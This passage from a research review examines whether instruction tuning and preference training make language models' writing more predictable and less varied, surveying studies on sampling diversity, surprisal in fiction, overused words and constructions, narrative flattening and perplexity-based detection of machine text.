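| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

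The paper's own summary percentages are lower, especially for MBPP (38 per cent), but the same tasks are at the extremes. On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among wrong answers, while on requests with constraints, such as a required length or keyword, most of it was among acceptable answers.

The comparison is imperfect because the second figure includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model's scores therefore cover only problems it could solve, which were probably easier and may have less varied solutions. If so, the true narrowing among correct answers is larger than the table shows.

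On school mathematics problems, tuning mainly made the model give the right answer reliably. Given 16 attempts, the base model already found that answer at least once on 95 per cent of problems, about as often as the tuned models. But the base model benefited more from variety. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, and the final Think model's by only 0.4 points.

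The objection is harder to test for stories, because no checker can mark a plot as wrong. An incoherent story counts as an error in a loose sense, but two different stories can both be good.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions on tasks where being predictable is a fault. The tuned versions are Meta's Instruct model and three models trained with the Tulu recipe, one stopped after supervised fine-tuning, one stopped after DPO, and one taken through the full recipe.

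In the first test, each model answered 1,500 requests for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The tuned models chose 7 far more often, and Meta's Instruct model chose it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the tuned models were roughly ten times or more further from an even spread than the base models. People also tend to pick 7 as a random number, so tuning appears to have strengthened a preference the base models already had.

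The models then played games against an opponent that could see the probability of each possible move and always countered the likeliest. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of several hiding places and the opponent searched one. The scores for the 70-billion-parameter models are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
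| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, up to DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, complete | −34 | −34 |
| Llama Instruct | −50 | −38 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered performance somewhat, and the versions with preference training did even worse. Even the best base model lost more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it won.

The last task was to write a four-line poem on an everyday subject. For each of four subjects, West and Potts took five poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, Meta's Instruct model and the complete Tulu model. People compared the poems in pairs and judged which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred overall. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, the most pleasant on none and the most preferred on one. On coffee, its winning poem opened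 with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a favoured Tulu poem began "Rich aroma fills the air".

Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Raters could recognise original poems but did not especially prefer them. If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, training will favour pleasant poems over original ones, even if nobody intends to make the output predictable. The study had only 20 poems per model, and the contests reward each model's best poem instead of its typical one. Most of the base model's poems were unpopular, and their median preference rank was 10.5 out of 15.

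### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that repeatedly gives the same answer may still have learned that other answers are common. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 separate requests. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one response, it correctly gave 70 and 30 per cent.

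The same thing happened with other targets. Total variation distance measures the gap between the target and the model's answers, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Across five of these targets, it averaged 0.52 for repeated sampling and 0.03 for descriptions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of requests. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent.

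Raising the temperature could not fix this. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the two most likely answers were more than 14 nats apart, which makes the first over a million times as likely as the second. Temperature divides this gap, so a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues then compared smaller base models with their tuned versions. Here are the average distances from five target distributions:

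| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The published description of Mistral's tuning mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Each stage builds on the one before it, so we can't tell from these figures what each would do alone.

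A version of Qwen2.5 given much more next-token training, mostly on code, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base model, so further training alone did not cause the decline. In another test, Jang and colleagues took the changes that tuning had made to a model's parameters and added different proportions of them to the base model. The model sampled worse as the proportion rose, and at 125 per cent it sampled worse than the released version.

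When the prompt states the percentages, the model can describe the distribution by repeating them, so the contrast between describing and sampling is less surprising. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center public opinion surveys without the results. In one version, it answered each question as 100 people, with profiles covering age, education, party and other traits. In the other, it gave a single response estimating the spread of public answers. The estimates were much closer to the real results, with an average distance of 0.22, against 0.46 for the simulated answers. When GPT-4o answered the same question 50 times with the same profile, all 50 answers were identical in 57 per cent of cases.

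This is what one would expect if pre-training had taught the model reasonably well how people differ, and tuning had then taught it to commit to a single answer. Scoring each answer on its own encourages this, because the average reward is highest when the model always gives the highest-scoring answer. In the formula for the optimum, only the KL penalty pushes towards keeping the other answers.

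## Predictability and what writers aim for

Premise C is that more probable prose is worse by writers' own standards. Those standards differ between genres, and few mention probability. Some well-known writing advice is to choose unexpected wording, but much of it is to use the plainest word available.

### What writers and critics have asked for

George Orwell came close to premise C in "Politics and the English Language" (1946). He told writers never to use a figure of speech they were used to seeing in print, because ready-made phrases save people from working out what they mean. Such phrases have little surprisal after the first few words. For example, "unturned" is almost certain after "leave no stone". But Orwell also told writers to prefer short words to long ones and everyday words to jargon, and short everyday words are usually more probable. Deciding on a meaning before choosing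 the words can make a sentence more or less predictable.

Writers who aim for exactness can also use common words. Gustave Flaubert searched for the *mot juste*, the one right word, and that word can be a common one, such as "spade" for a spade. Grice's principle that speakers should be informative rules out stating the obvious, but not using common words.

The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky argued in "Art as Device" (1917) that habit stops people from noticing things, and that art helps them notice again by making the familiar strange. One of his examples is a Tolstoy story narrated by a horse that can't understand why people call land or animals "mine". Most of the horse's words are ordinary and the strangeness comes from its point of view, so a token-by-token predictability score could miss much of it.

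Other critics prize text that supports several readings. In *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930), William Empson gave many reasons why Shakespeare's comparison of winter branches to "bare ruined choirs" fits, including that choirs were places for singing and had carved wood and coloured glass around them. Wolfgang Iser held that stories need gaps for readers to fill. The number of meanings a text supports is separate from its entropy, which concerns how many ways it might continue, so a line of predictable words can still have two meanings.

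### Where predictable prose is better

Some genres need predictable wording. Aircraft manufacturers write maintenance manuals in Simplified Technical English, which restricts writers to an approved vocabulary and generally allows one meaning per word. "Fall" means to move down under gravity, so a manual can't use it for a drop in pressure. If one step used "tighten" and the next "secure", a mechanic would have to work out whether they were different actions. Contracts repeat their defined terms for the same reason. Singers of oral epics also relied on stock phrases, such as "rosy-fingered dawn", to compose verse as they performed.

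Predictable wording in a manual also lets readers concentrate on what they could not have guessed, such as the torque setting for a particular bolt. Replacing that setting with a more probable one would make the sentence easier to predict, but it would also make the instruction wrong. Premise C is therefore false as a claim about all prose, though it might still hold for fiction.

### Surprising words and random ones

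Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* opens on a cold April day with the clocks "striking thirteen". Readers expect a number no higher than twelve, so they can infer that this world differs from theirs, which the rest of the book confirms. A random word such as "gravel" would have been more surprising, but readers would have learned nothing from it. A surprise that serves a purpose often makes other parts of the text easier to predict or understand, as a punchline does for the set-up before it.

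Surprisal can't separate the two cases, because a random word and a well-chosen one can be equally improbable. It can also be low for a word that surprises a new reader, such as "thirteen", if the model has memorised the novel's opening.

### Professional stories and model continuations

Some theorists have linked literary value directly to information theory. Umberto Eco's *The Open Work* (1962), for example, associates openness to interpretation with higher entropy. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tests a related idea on two collections of short fiction, one of stories published in *The New Yorker* from 2010 to 2019 and the other, Tell Me a Story, from workshops for skilled writers.

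Sui tested 28 open models, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. At each sentence break, a model received the whole story so far and wrote a continuation with exactly as many tokens as the author's next sentence. The same model then measured the surprisal of both. Depending on the model, the author's sentences had about two to four times as much surprisal per token as the model's continuations.

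The table gives median results for some of the models on the *New Yorker* stories. The ratio is the surprisal of the author's sentence divided by the surprisal of the model's sentence.

| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, tuned | Own surprisal, base (nats) | Own surprisal, tuned (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.21 | 3.92 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 2.20 | 3.33 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 2.18 | 3.02 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
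| OLMo 2, 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 2.13 | 2.08 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

Base models of all sizes had ratios a little above 2. Instruction tuning raised the ratio in most families, though less in the larger models, and reasoning models showed a similar rise. The ratio rose because the models' own sentences became less surprising and the authors' sentences became more surprising. In OLMo 3 7B, tuning raised the surprisal of the authors' sentences from roughly 2.5 to 3.0 nats per token. Llama and Mistral were exceptions, which suggests that post-training need not have this effect.

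### When a model scores its own writing

These ratios are hard to interpret because a model scoring its own text has an advantage. In the earlier example, novelists wrote "said" 70 per cent of the time and "growled" 10 per cent. Suppose a second group swaps those two figures. The two groups' choices are equally varied, but a perfect model of the first group would give the second group's verbs an average surprisal of 1.97 nats, about two and a half times the 0.80 nats it would give the first group's. A high ratio can therefore reflect a difference in habits rather than in predictability.

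Sui checked this by having Llama 3.1 8B score the continuations of four other tuned models. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Tuned model | Ratio, scored by itself | Ratio, scored by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 3.92 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 3.27 | 1.14 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 3.33 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 3.27 | 1.09 |

Human sentences were still more surprising than every model's, on both collections, but by only 2 to 16 per cent. Llama had also been post-trained, so it may share habits with the other models that make their text easier for it to predict. Premise B, that models in use write more probable text than people do, still holds for these four models, but the difference is small. Sui did not repeat the check for base models.

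Another weakness is that the software gave exact probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each point. For any other token an author had used, Sui estimated the log-probability by subtracting 2 nats from that of the twentieth. Many such tokens are far less probable than that, so this should understate the surprisal of human text and make the gap look smaller than it is.

Sui puts more weight on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which here is the average fall in a token's surprisal when the model is given the preceding story as well as the sentence itself. When Llama scored the *New Yorker* stories, the preceding text lowered surprisal by 1.3 nats per token for the authors' sentences and by 1.7 to 1.9 for the models' continuations, which therefore followed more closely from what came before.

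However, a high PMI is not always a sign of formulaic prose. When Sui raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, the PMI gap between people and models became two to three times larger for all four models tested, including Llama 3.1, whose output had become incoherent.

### Other kinds of text and quality

Sui repeated the comparison on student essays, Reuters news and amateur stories from Reddit, using eight tuned models that scored their own text. The median ratio was 3.1 for essays and stories and 3.3 for news, so the gap in surprisal was not specific to fiction. The gap in PMI was about 25 per cent wider for stories than for essays or news. Judged by the ratio alone, the models' craft would be slightly worse in news reports than in stories.

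To test whether more surprising text was also better, Sui scored it with a program trained on experts' preferences between pieces of creative writing. The average rank correlation between score and surprisal was 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for the models'. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in rank. The correlation was strongest in the Reddit and workshop stories and close to zero for human authors' sentences in *The New Yorker*. In the workshop stories, the quality of human text appeared to peak at about two standard deviations above average surprisal by most models' figures, but allowing for such a peak improved the fit very little.

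The test could easily have missed a stronger link. The program scored passages of 150 to 400 words, each made up of the story so far and one new sentence, so most of the text it scored was the same for the author and the model. The passages also came only from story openings.

The positive correlation contrasts with the results for GPT-2, whose passages crowdworkers rated higher as they became more probable, across most of the range that sampling reached. The two results are compatible because GPT-2's improbable passages were often incoherent, whereas published authors usually have a reason for writing an improbable sentence. Sui acknowledges that token-based scores can't fully separate constructive ambiguity from text to which a model merely assigns low probability.

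### A conflict over base models

Sui's result for base models conflicts with that of Cao and colleagues, who found that entropy starts near the loss on human text and rises above it as a model writes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same pattern for GPT-2. Both sets of measurements compare a model's surprisal on human text with its surprisal on its own text, so self-scoring cannot explain the disagreement.

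Length explains part of the difference. Sui's continuations averaged about 22 tokens and always began from an author's real text, so the models had little chance to drift. But without drift, the ratio should be about 1, where Cao and colleagues' models began, not 2.

Sui's results offer little support for another possibility, that professional fiction is harder to predict than the Reddit stories Cao and colleagues used. The tuned Llama model had a ratio of 2.17 on stories from the same Reddit forum, almost the same as on *The New Yorker*.

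The surprisal of the base models' own sentences, about 1.1 nats per token, also looks low for unaltered sampling. It is less than half what Cao and colleagues measured when a Qwen model wrote ordinary encyclopedia prose. The two teams may have set up their software or recorded probabilities differently. Running the same base model through both procedures would help show whether that explains the gap. Until someone does this, Sui's ratios are weak evidence that base models write more predictably than people.

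Researchers can also estimate entropy from word patterns alone, without using a model to score the text. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for text from two groups of models and found fewer bits per word than in the Open American National Corpus, a collection of American speech and writing. However, the estimates barely changed with temperature, so the method may be too coarse for this purpose.

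### Narrative flattening

A story can also be predictable in how it moves from one sentence to the next. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured this by cutting human stories at four points, between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through, and having models finish them. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the 230 in Tell Me a Story and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing site. They sampled the continuations from four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, at temperature 1.2 and top-p 0.95.

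To follow a story's theme, the researchers measured the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next. Their score for unevenness is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. Stories that dwell on one subject and then jump to another score high, and stories that move in equal steps score low. A classifier also labelled the main emotion in each sentence, and a third measure captured how much style varied from story to story. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

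| Continuation by | Unevenness of theme | Conflict (% of sentences) | Surprise or curiosity (%) | Neutral (%) | Variance in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.104 | 20 | 21 | 29 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 47 | 33 | 13 | 6.03 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.089 | 11 | 26 | 35 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 8 | 14 | 43 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 8 | 13 | 45 | 0.52 |

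Thematic unevenness was 8 per cent below the human level for the base model, 15 per cent below after fine-tuning and 22 per cent below after DPO. It fell because the model's steps had become more alike, not just because they were shorter. The final model's average step was in fact slightly longer than the human writers'.

In one example, a human author and the final model each continue a story about snorkelling. In the author's version, the narrator floats and wishes the moment would last, until a bell clangs from the boat and it is time for lunch. The model instead adds a shadow on the seabed and sustains the suspense. Its version is smoother than the author's, which cuts abruptly to lunch. In other pairs, Li and colleagues also found that authors often jumped to a new scene or mood where the model wrote a transition.

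The evidence for the base model's 8 per cent shortfall is weaker. When stories were cut at 40 per cent, the model scored 0.106 against the human writers' 0.107, and the gap appeared only at later cuts. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 sentences, while the human writers' averaged 56. The base model scored 0.100 when it was given a written instruction like the one the tuned models received, against 0.101 for the human writers in that comparison. On the other two collections, it matched or slightly exceeded the human level, while the final model fell 17 to 23 per cent below it. Post-training therefore accounts for most of the thematic flattening.

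The base model expressed more emotion than human writers, with conflict in nearly half its sentences. Post-training then reduced conflict and surprise to below the human level, while sadness and fear ended slightly above it. The classifier was right only about two thirds of the time in a four-way test, but Li and colleagues calculate that its errors would make the gap look smaller.

The style results depend more on the prompt. In a separate comparison on *The New Yorker*, adding the instruction cut the base model's variance from 3.0 to 0.7 times the human level. DPO and reinforcement learning then lowered it to less than 0.4. Although the instruction asked for the same tone, style and voice as the original, the final model wrote in nearly the same style for all three collections. That style was close to that of the workshop and self-published stories and far from that of *The New Yorker*.

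Li and colleagues dispute the idea that post-training works like a good editor, removing excess and keeping the voice consistent. They reply that the final model least resembles heavily edited *New Yorker* stories, and that it ended further from human levels of emotion than the base model. Their figures support the point about style but barely support the one about emotion. The final model was slightly further than the base model from human writers in its share of neutral sentences, but much closer on conflict, where it was 12 percentage points below them and the base model was 27 above.

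Li and colleagues did not ask readers to rate the continuations, and they make no claim about quality. Evenness might bother readers of literary fiction but please other readers. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, an automatic judge strongly preferred tuned models' stories to a base model's.

### Prediction and purpose

A more philosophical argument for premise C is that good writing serves a purpose and a predictor has none. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*. He estimated that a 10,000-word story involves about 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes far fewer, so the program has to supply the rest. If it does so by averaging other writers' choices, Chiang argued, the result will be bland.

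The usual reply is that a good predictor of purposeful writing has to model the writers' purposes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the name, a model has to make sense of the clues, which the author planted for a reason. Andreas's artificial encyclopedia provides some small-scale evidence, since a network trained only to predict its articles came to represent what kind of author was writing.

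This answers the claim that prediction takes no account of purpose, but modelling a purpose is different from having one. A short prompt may not specify a story's purpose, and a model that samples from left to right then settles it only as it writes. In a mystery, for example, a novelist can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, while a model writing without a plan has to write clues before it has fixed the solution they must fit. A reasoning model can draft a plan first, and the person writing the prompt can supply a purpose.

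The even, muted quality of an assistant's stories came mostly from post-training. Base models were trained only to predict, so if the lack of a purpose made prose flat, they would write the flattest stories. In *Narrative Flattening*, the base model's stories were instead overwrought and erratic in style. Readers have also preferred models' prose after fine-tuning on a single author's books, which is again training in prediction. A missing purpose may still help explain why a base model's stories wander.

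## Words and constructions that models overuse

Readers often recognise machine prose by particular habits, such as the verb "delve" or sentences built on "not X, but Y". Many of these habits are rare in human writing, so models aren't simply favouring common wording, and it isn't obvious in what sense such prose is probable.

### Grammar

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured the grammatical habits on English texts from six genres, including news, fiction, academic writing and film scripts. They gave six models the first 500 words or so of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style and tone. They then compared the result with what the human author had written next. The main comparison covered 8,290 texts and used a list of 66 features by the linguist Douglas Biber. These are some of GPT-4o's rates, as multiples of the human rate:

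| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she left surprised him" | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal co-ordination | "safe and effective" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "The door was opened" | about 0.5 |

The tuned versions of Llama 3 also favored the first four constructions. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates, so pre-training on web text does not produce this style by itself. Larger models differed from people in much the same way as smaller ones.

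A classifier using only these features could typically tell one model's writing from human writing with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy. A simpler classifier, which weighs each feature separately, did about as well on the tuned models but was only about 75 per cent accurate on Llama's base models. Accuracy fell considerably on research abstracts by GPT-3.5, so the features that identify a model's text depend on the model and the genre.

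Other studies describe a similar shift towards impersonal prose. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models' essays had 50 per cent fewer pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than people's. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models increased adjective use by at least 40 per cent. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) adds negations and adverbial clauses to the list, but the features it studied only moderately separated original scientific text from text modified by models.

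*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines language models' habit of writing "not X, but Y". Its title comes from the classical name for correcting oneself in mid-speech. The paper attributes the habit mainly to RLHF, and also to copywriting and motivational posts in the training data. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares people with tuned models but not with a base model.

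### Favoured words

Vocabulary shows the same split between base and tuned models. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, with "tapestry" appearing in 23 per cent of its texts. Such words are unremarkable in some fiction, but GPT-4o also used them in genres where people rarely do. The Llama base models' most overused words formed no such pattern. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

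Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, identified words that models overuse by analysing 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 rather than generating text. They projected each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024 and looked for words that had risen far above the projection. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 14 times as many and "showcasing" in 11 times as many. Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 concerned style rather than subject matter, and two thirds of those were verbs. In the COVID years, almost all the excess words concerned subject matter, such as "respiratory".

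Common words rose too, so models don't overuse words just because they are rare. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33 per cent.

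In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) listed 50 words whose recent rise in scientific writing had no obvious explanation. To test whether ChatGPT overuses them, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They needed new abstracts because authors may have edited the model's output in published ones. ChatGPT overused 21 of the 50 words, including "delves" and "underscores".

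### Where the preference comes from

Juzek and Ward tested whether ChatGPT overuses these 21 words because they were common in its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what that data contained, so they searched likely sources: research preprints, Wikipedia and a large collection of news and transcripts. The words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Another theory is that the people who supplied feedback speak a variety of English in which the words are common, such as Nigerian English. Samples of English from around the world did not support this, although most of them contain only about a million words.

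Juzek and Ward also asked online participants to choose between ChatGPT abstracts with and without the overused words. If people prefer such words, RLHF could have taught models to use them. The result was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. "Delve" was by then well known as a sign of ChatGPT, so these participants may have reacted differently from the raters whose judgements helped train the model.

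In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (June 2026), Juzek, Ming and Hernandez replaced hand-picked lists with two automatic scores. They split each of 42,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT in half and had base and tuned models from six families continue the first halves. They then took 50 consecutive words from the same relative position in each continuation and in the human original. They recorded only whether each word occurred, to stop one odd text from dominating, as one had with "Deborah".

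The Lexical Alignment Score measures how much more often a word occurs in a model's continuations than in people's. The Triangulated Preference Shift also uses the base model to estimate how much of the overuse arose in preference training. Without manual selection, the method identified "suggest", "additionally" and "strategy" as overused.

The second score doesn't isolate the effect of preference training as well as its name implies. The tuned models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and comparing them with base models can't separate the effects of the two stages. The researchers also used greedy decoding, which exaggerates slight preferences.

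### Rare overall but likely in context

"Tapestry" and "delve" are improbable words if we consider only how often people use them. But a word's overall frequency is an average of its probability over all contexts, and it can be far more probable in some of them. For a word w in a context c:

−log P(w | c) = −log P(w) − log [P(w | c) / P(w)]

The left side is the word's surprisal in context. The first term on the right depends only on its overall frequency, and the last is its pointwise mutual information (PMI), the reduction that comes from the context. Suppose that a writer can choose between these two words at some point in a sentence:

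| | Overall frequency | Surprisal from frequency alone | Probability in context | Surprisal in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| Rare word | 1 in 100,000 | 17 bits | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

Choosing the rare word makes the vocabulary less ordinary and the sentence more predictable.

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, found this combination in news writing. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 articles in its own words while keeping the facts the same, then compared each rewrite with its original. They measured surprisal with OPT-125M, a small and much older model, so GPT-5.6 was not scoring its own text.

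| Measure | Average change in the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Surprisal per token | −6.5% |
| Word length | +6.1% |
| Average word frequency | −7.6% |
| Lexical diversity | +31.8% |

The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Long words often take several tokens, and the last of these are usually easy to predict, so a text with longer words can be more predictable per token on average even if its whole words are just as hard to guess. The frequency figure depends mainly on the most common words. Because "the" makes up about one word in twenty, dropping a few instances of it lowers the average far more than replacing "use" with "utilise". Word length and lexical diversity are better evidence of less ordinary vocabulary. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* also found greater diversity in the models' writing, and in one group of texts the models scored about twice as high as people on the same measure.

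People tend to read rare words more slowly and predictable words faster. Cekini and colleagues trained a program on eye-tracking data to estimate the net effect. It predicted that the rewrites would take 1.6 per cent longer to read per word but 1.2 per cent less time in total, because they were shorter. The researchers did not time anyone reading these articles, and both differences are well below the program's typical error of about 8 per cent for a single text.

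A rare word can also become likely because tuning has raised its probability, even in contexts where few people would choose it. Text full of such words would have low surprisal under a tuned model but not under a base model. Juzek and Ward's tests with Llama 2 fit this pattern. Higher figures here mean less predictable text:

| Scored by | People's abstracts | ChatGPT's abstracts |
|---|---|---|
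| Llama 2 base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were 16 per cent more predictable than people's under the chat model, but 1 per cent less predictable under the base model. Premise B, that models in use write more probable text than people do, therefore holds for these abstracts only under the chat model. The averages cover every word, so they can't show that "delve" and similar words caused the difference. Some of the human abstracts may also have been in Llama 2's training data, which would lower their surprisal.

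### Predictable text that compresses badly

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found that GPT-2 could predict machine writing more easily than human writing in a set of 200 texts, with an average perplexity of 30.2 against 40.0. Yet the compression program gzip shrank the machine texts less, to 58.7 per cent of their original size, against 54.1 per cent for the human texts. Creanga and Dinu suggest that models choose safe continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do.

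The two results are compatible because gzip starts with no knowledge of English. It saves space mainly by replacing a string of characters with a pointer to an earlier copy in the same text. GPT-2 can predict a cliché that appears only once, but gzip has no earlier copy to point to. Conversely, a person who repeats a few plain words in unexpected places writes text that compresses well but is hard to predict.

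In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compressed texts of nearly equal length from the collection that Reinhart and colleagues had built, and found that the models' texts shrank more than people's. The gap widened after about 20 sentences, even though the GPT-4o models used a relatively varied vocabulary. In a separate comparison of short posts, those by AI agents on the social network Moltbook were slightly harder to compress than people's posts on Reddit.

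Text length may explain part of the conflict. Gzip finds less repetition in short texts, and the machine texts in Creanga and Dinu's wider dataset had about a fifth fewer verbs than the human ones, so they were probably shorter. Most of them also came from Bloomz, an older model. So how well a text compresses is an unreliable sign of who wrote it.

### Low perplexity as a sign of machine text

Perplexity alone would not reliably separate machine text from human text in Creanga and Dinu's sample, even if machine text tends to have lower perplexity. The standard deviation was 12 for machine text and 19 for human text, so the two groups overlapped widely. If both followed a bell curve, a program that flagged everything below the best cutoff as machine text would sort only about 65 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

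The rule can also get the direction wrong, as it would for the unaltered GPT-2 samples that Holtzman and colleagues tested. Human writing can have very low perplexity too, if it is formulaic, like a contract, or if the scoring model has memorised it.

More refined methods use relative probabilities. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how they affect its probability. Hadad and colleagues explain that machine text tends to be near a local peak in probability, where most changes make it less probable. Binoculars compares two closely related models' probabilities for the same text, so that an unusual subject alone doesn't make the text look human.

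The paper that introduced the Binoculars detector reported accurate detection, but Creanga and Dinu measured an accuracy of 50.3 per cent. In their test, the score ranked a machine text and a human text the wrong way round in about 78 per cent of pairs. That is far worse than chance, which suggests that the signal was present but was reversed by the old generator or the set-up. Hadad and colleagues note that detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar domains, new models and paraphrased text, and that OpenAI withdrew its own classifier because it was too inaccurate.

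A low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model wrote any particular text. Grammatical features identified model prose much better in Reinhart and colleagues' study than a perplexity cutoff could have in Creanga and Dinu's, though the two studies used different texts. Much of what makes model prose recognisable seems to be the constructions it uses, which an average probability doesn't measure.

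### Elias in the lighthouse

Models also overuse certain characters and settings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 5,000 stories each, using open-ended prompts such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent and the name Elias in 27 per cent.

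Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in human fiction and in the training data of OLMo 3, which its developers have published. These are uses per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
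| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The words are most common in the post-training fiction, but they are still far rarer there than in the models' own stories. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. The share is 3 per cent in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8 per cent among the preferred answers used for DPO, and 11 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Much of the remaining fiction is fan fiction, and some of it is crude or sexual.

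Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of these words in the training data does not explain how often models use them. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving a small stock of safe stories, but they did not test this.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that OLMo 3 learned the pattern from a relatively small set of 3,053 stories. They did not retrain a model without those stories, so nobody knows whether removing them would get rid of the name Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes their finding more strongly, as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to 3,053 source documents.

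Preference training could in principle amplify a rare name this much. The name Elias appears in about 0.02 per cent of human stories on a Reddit writing forum. That share would rise to about 27 per cent, by the formula for the optimum of reward training with β at 0.1, if every story with the name scored 0.76 points higher than every story without it. It is unknown whether any reward model scores stories this way.

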